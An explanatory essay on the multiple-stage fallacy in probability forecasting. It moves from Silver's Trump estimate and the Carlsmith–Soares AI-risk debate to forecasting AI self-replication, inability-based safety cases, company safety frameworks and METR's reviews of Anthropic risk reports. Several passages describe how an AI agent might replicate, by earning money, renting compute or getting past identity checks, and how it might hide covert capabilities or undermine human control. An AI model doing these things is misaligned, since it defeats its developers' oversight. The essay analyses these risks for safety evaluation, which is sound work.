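In August 2015 Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the path to the nomination into six stages: an early free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the Iowa and New Hampshire contests, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, he gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

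By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance of winning the nomination would have been 25%, but betting markets put it at about 75%. The sixth stage was supposed to be a convention fight, but Trump won so many delegates that there wasn't one.

A single result is evidence against a 2% forecast but can't prove it wrong, since events with a 2% chance should happen one time in 50. Someone who had given Trump a 16% chance would have assigned the outcome ten times the probability that multiplying the six stages produced. The market price is a separate reason for doubt, because it contradicted the 50% figures before anyone knew the outcome.

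### Silver's explanation

In May 2016 Silver wrote that FiveThirtyEight had made a big mistake and had not just been unlucky. Its early figures for Trump were educated guesses, while almost all its other forecasts came from a statistical model. According to Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right*, Silver said that he and his staff had been "acting like pundits" and had changed their minds too slowly.

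Silver raised his estimate from 2% in August to 5% in September, about 7% in early December and 12 or 13% in early January, according to quotes in Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016). No state had voted by then, so at least four of the six stages remained. Four stages at 50% each would give 6%, so Silver had already become more optimistic about Trump's chances than his original stages implied.

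Silver had not built a model because there was too little historical data, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. Silver told WNYC Studios that the modern system of primaries dates from 1972, which left only 10 to 15 earlier contests to draw on. In the 2012 race, he had criticised experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver felt he had "over-learned" from this and become the overconfident expert himself.

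In hindsight, Silver thought 10 or 15% would have been an appropriate forecast, partly because none of six to eight comparable earlier candidates had won, according to a passage quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016). If we assume beforehand that every success rate is equally likely, as Google DeepMind did for its milestones, no wins in eight gives an estimate of 10%, and none in six gives 12.5%.

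In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Sam Wang (2016), who forecasts elections at Princeton, argued that Silver's new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. He doubted that Silver would have revised his estimate if Trump had lost. Wang's own approach used only polls and had worked well in January, so better evidence was available at the time, whatever the right starting figure was.

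### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, blamed the way Silver divided the problem into stages. He used "multiple-stage fallacy" to mean listing many stages, assigning each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities into a misleadingly small number. He described three mistakes that usually cause it.

One mistake is failing to update on having passed the earlier stages. The figure for the fifth stage should be a conditional success rate, meaning Trump's chance of passing it if he has already passed the first four. If passing the first stage raises his chance at each later one from 50% to 80%, his chance of passing all six is 0.5 × 0.8^5, or about 16%, roughly ten times the original figure.

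The chance rises because each success is evidence that the candidate is strong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, with a 40% chance of passing each stage, and a 20% chance that he is a strong one, with a 90% chance of passing each. His overall chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, the same as Silver's estimate. The table shows how the forecast should change if Trump keeps winning.

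| Stage | Chance that Trump is strong, given earlier wins | Chance of passing this stage | Chance, at the start, of getting through this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11% |

The forecast at the start is 11%, seven times what six stages at 50% each would give. After four wins, the chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market price in March. The numbers are invented, and other assumptions would give different results, but the example shows that a forecaster can start with a low estimate and later become confident without being inconsistent. This update is hard to make in advance. Yudkowsky suspected that people who only imagine a surprising success change their minds much less than people who see it happen.

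Another mistake is reluctance to assign high probabilities, which can seem overconfident, particularly to people who have read about overconfidence. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage will give a six-stage event at most a 26% chance and a 20-stage event at most about 1%. A market price of 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and an 80% chance at the convention after that.

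The remaining mistake is to ignore paths that skip a stage. Trump skipped the convention fight, but ignoring that possibility mattered less than failing to update, because removing one 50% stage only doubles the forecast from 1.6% to 3.1%.

Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning goes too far, as the programmer Jeff Kaufman argued. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work, and Yudkowsky had cited his work as an extreme example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that he saw only one likely path to success. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough to update on them fully, and that his first version had included so many categories of "other" problems that they added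 up to a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's best example in favour of multiplying is how businesses estimate the number of people who will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Multiplying the rates for each step works better there than guessing the total. But a business can measure what share of the customers who reach one step go on to the next, so its rates already account for success at the earlier steps, whereas Silver had to imagine how such success would change Trump's chances.

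### Why people overrate chains judged as a whole

People tend to make the opposite mistake when they judge a whole chain at once. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people a choice between two bets. The first was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning (0.9^7) and the first had a 50% chance.

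People also preferred the 50% bet to one that needed at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with only 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. They therefore seemed to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain would succeed, and to underestimate the chance of at least one success in several tries. The bets were too close in value to show how large these errors were.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained the result as anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. Someone who starts from 90% per draw doesn't lower it enough for seven draws. Writing out the stages and multiplying their probabilities fixes this error by calculating the full adjustment.

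But multiplying also magnifies any error in the individual figures. If a cautious forecaster lowers seven true chances of 90% to 75% each, the product falls from 48% to 13%. The same person could therefore overestimate a chain's chance of success when judging it as a whole and greatly underestimate it after splitting it into stages. People in Bar-Hillel's experiment could work out the exact chance of each draw, because they knew how many marbles were red and the draws were independent. Silver didn't know the chance of passing each stage or how closely the stages were connected.

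### Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's objection

The same dispute arose over an influential estimate of the danger from AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) split the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on those before it. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave much higher figures than Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

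| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
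| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 69% |

Soares objected that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%. The answer then tends towards 1 in 64 with six premises and 1 in 8 with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came largely from the format. Soares's own estimate was 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that he had not fully avoided the problem.

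Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He warned in his report that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are, that adding premises tends to lower the result, and that the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. He included a version with three premises, which also gave about 5%. This agreement is only weak reassurance, because he deliberately kept the figures in the two versions consistent.

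A forecast also depends on which outcome the forecaster breaks into required steps. In Carlsmith's version, catastrophe requires six things to happen, so humanity survives if any one of them fails. Soares gave an example in which survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying moderate guesses of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

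Carlsmith replied that some events do need many things to happen, such as being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He also pointed out that Soares's three conditions were not strictly necessary, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. Soares's illustration therefore leaves out other routes to survival, which is one of the mistakes on Yudkowsky's list.

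Carlsmith partly conceded the point about correlation. He agreed that a good argument should make any common cause, such as the possibility that Trump was a very effective campaigner, a separate premise. He was also considering a higher figure for the fifth premise, because if AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, people might be likely to lose control altogether. Raising that premise from 40% to 60% would raise the total from 5% to 8%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

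The format explains only a small part of the gap between the two men's estimates. Going from three premises to six lowered Soares's estimate by eight percentage points, but his six-premise estimate was still 64 points above Carlsmith's. Most of the gap comes from disagreements about AI and society. Putting Soares's figures for just the third and fifth premises into Carlsmith's estimate raises it from 5% to 27%. These premises are about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could recover after a serious failure.

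### Estimating the chance of replication

Forecasts of autonomous replication can go wrong in the same ways. Suppose a forecaster thinks a future model is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of four required steps, or weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance is 50% at each step, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%. The correct answer is 33%, because the model has a 50% chance of being strong, and a strong model would pass all four steps 66% of the time. An agent that has already earned money and obtained computers is probably strong.

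Forecasters should therefore estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the agent has completed all the earlier ones. This doesn't always raise the estimate. An agent that obtained its money by fraud has passed the payment step, but investigators may now be looking for it. Success at software is also weak evidence that an agent can produce an identity document.

The forecaster must also count the alternative routes, allowing for any defences they share. But counting routes can make a forecast too high, just as counting stages can make it too low. People who are reluctant to give a stage a probability near 100% may also be reluctant to give a route a probability near 0%. A forecaster who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance of working will conclude that there is a 65% chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 1%, the chance that at least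 one works is just under 10%.

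## Ruling out a danger because one step fails: company safety frameworks

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of each stage has to estimate all of them. An AI company deciding whether to release a model can sometimes avoid this by finding one step that autonomous replication requires and the model reliably fails. The model then cannot replicate autonomously, however good it is at everything else. Researchers call this an inability argument.

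Passing the step would not show that the model can replicate. The model might fail at a step that nobody tested, or pass each step alone but fail when it had to do them in sequence. The table shows how unequally a pass and a failure can change a company's estimate of the chance that its model can replicate. It assumes that the estimate starts at 10% and that a model unable to replicate would still pass the tested step 60% of the time.

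| Chance that a capable model fails the test anyway | Estimate after a failure | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 15% |
| 30% | 7.7% | 11.5% |

Failing a good test almost rules out replication, while passing one raises the estimate by only about half. Neither result changes the estimate much if the test misses 30% of capable models.

### Four premises

The argument holds only if the step is necessary on the route the company examined, no other route avoids it, the test drew out the model's best performance, and neither the model nor its tools will improve enough for the model to pass before the next test.

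The argument is a kind of conjunctive task, since all four premises must hold. If a company is 90% sure of each premise and the premises are independent, it can be only about 66% sure that all four are true. To be 99% sure of all four, it would need to be about 99.75% sure of each. If a premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but the company would need another reason to think so.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a formal version of this reasoning. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. First, a red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways the model or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them. The red team then designs proxy tasks, safer stand-ins for the harmful activities, so that a model that fails them could not carry out any strategy on the list. The developer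 must show that the model fails these tasks even after further training on human demonstrations, that such training reliably brings out the ability if it exists, and that the model will remain incapable while it is in use. The red team must also be about as good at finding strategies as the users and the model.

Proxy tasks that are truly necessary are hard to find. Clymer and colleagues give the example of setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as a proxy for a model supporting itself and replicating on the internet. But an agent that could not open that account might earn money elsewhere, or start with some, so its failure would not show that it could not replicate. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which could reveal routes the developer had missed.

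The third premise often fails because testers use worse tools than users do. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% over a simple one, according to UK AISI. The newest models in a simple harness had generally done worse than the best agents built on the previous generation. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Training a model further on demonstrations is a stronger way to find out what it can do, but this can also fail, for example if the model would solve the task in a way the demonstrations don't cover.

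The fourth premise is hardest to meet for a model that anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a private model if a better harness makes it dangerous, but a downloadable model has to remain incapable for as long as people keep and improve copies of it.

Clymer and colleagues require the model to be too weak to replicate even on unmonitored machines with plenty of computing power. An argument that replication will fail because banks and cloud providers would reject the agent does not meet that standard. It is closer to what they call a control argument, in which restrictions stop a model that might otherwise succeed. But a developer cannot test and strengthen a bank's restrictions as it can its own.

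### Replication in company policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Autonomous replication was originally one of the abilities that would trigger AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections against misuse and the theft of weights. Clymer and colleagues summarised the reasoning behind that rule by saying that a model is probably safe if it cannot replicate, or if its weights are secure and the company monitors what it does on the company's servers. The first condition now looks too generous, because an agent could do harm inside its developer's network without replicating elsewhere, as in the small rogue deployments that METR considered plausible.

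According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024) turned replication into a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 change, objected that the new policy only noted in brackets that replication might deserve attention, and did not mention a model copying its own weights out of the company. The earlier policy had aimed to contain the model as well as to keep thieves out, although the critique conceded that this had meant little in practice at ASL-3.

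When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it gave no separate reason for removing replication. Its general reasons were that the capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act, and a company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It gave biology as an example of the ambiguity. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

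This shows the asymmetry of the inability argument, which stops working once a model passes the easy tests and has no equally simple replacement. That is a fair reason to distrust a threshold based on component scores, but a weaker reason to drop replication from the framework, because Palisade Research has since measured success over much of the chain. Dropping it probably had little immediate effect, since Anthropic had been applying ASL-3 safeguards to its relevant models since May 2025, mainly because of chemical and biological risks. But evidence that a model can replicate would no longer trigger those safeguards by itself.

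OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when the second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so the ability no longer affects whether OpenAI can release a model. OpenAI reserves tracked categories for risks that meet several criteria, including being plausible, severe and measurable. Research categories cover risks that could be severe but do not yet meet all the criteria. If replication fell short because it was hard to measure, that is less of an obstacle now.

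OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, which can catch a model that would replicate by hacking, but not one that would rent its machines. In August 2026 the company paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests put it above the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter *AI #181* reported that a wide release was still on track.

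Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed that threshold and added the risk that a model might deliberately undermine human control. This concern is broader, but addressing it doesn't require anyone to test whether the model can replicate.

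### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic still relies on arguments that its models lack the necessary abilities to rule out other dangers, and these arguments are becoming harder to make. In its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it wrote that confidently ruling out that the models had reached its threshold for automating AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

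Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so the case rested on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests and partly because there were no public reports that the model had automated any important field. The absence of such reports becomes evidence only after a model has been in use for some time, so it cannot support the decision to release the model.

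In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on more than the test scores.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered misalignment, the danger that models might pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its first claim was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also listed reasons for doubt, including that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believed or change suddenly as models grew. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since February, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

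In October, METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

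Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A second review in November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much more access to private data. It again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

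If a model is considered safe mainly because its capability is limited, the case for its safety weakens as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be capable of causing it, to try, and to get past the safeguards, with chances of 2%, 20% and 50%. The overall chance is 0.2%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 80% and the others stay the same, the overall chance rises 40-fold to 8%. To bring it back to 0.2%, the company would have to reduce the combined chance of the other two steps from 10% to 0.25%. METR had less confidence in the parts of the case that cover those two steps.

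*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on a model's inability to cause harm, and that later ones would have to argue that safeguards work or that the model can be trusted. Neither of these later arguments had well-established methods at the time. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as strong but unlikely to work for much more capable systems. They expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, could probably also support itself and replicate on the internet.

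### What better tests would include

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. An inability argument could be more precise than most such claims if the company named the step the model fails, published the test, and stated in advance which score would invalidate the argument and when the result would expire.

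It would also need complete runs, because only they can reveal routes missing from the list of steps. By the method Google DeepMind used for its milestones, 71 failures in a row are enough to put the upper limit on the success rate below 5%, but getting it below 1% takes 367. Those limits apply only to the test conditions, so a faulty harness would make all 367 runs uninformative.

Testers should also examine the hard step in isolation, with a person or a stronger model completing the steps before it. They should then supply the hard step and let the agent do everything else, which shows how much that step limits the agent's overall success. Two models might score the same on complete runs, each finishing the task 1% of the time, but for different reasons. The first passes the hard step 1.25% of the time and the rest 80% of the time, while the second passes each part 10% of the time. If a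 new tool raises success at the hard step to 90%, the first model will complete the task 72% of the time and the second only 9%.

A safety margin shows how far a model is from passing the task. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it with easier versions of the task, since a model that fails even those is further from danger than one that fails only the hardest. Margins are hard to establish in practice. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but the company said in 2024 that its techniques could not confidently predict such a buffer.

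The margin should determine the date of the next test. If time horizons must grow by a factor of m before models can do the hard step, and horizons double every D months, the test result stays valid for about D × log₂ m months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts 7.2 months. If testing takes two months and adding safeguards takes another two, the company must start the next test within about three months. Anthropic's 2024 policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, but at the current pace horizons would more than triple in six months.

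This formula works only for steps that get easier as time horizons grow. Passing an identity check may depend very little on the model's time horizon, and the result for that step could suddenly no longer hold if a provider dropped the check or someone gave the agent a verified account. A new model or a much better harness should also prompt a new test whatever the date, because Claude's success rate in Palisade's experiment rose from 16% to 81% between two models released three months apart.
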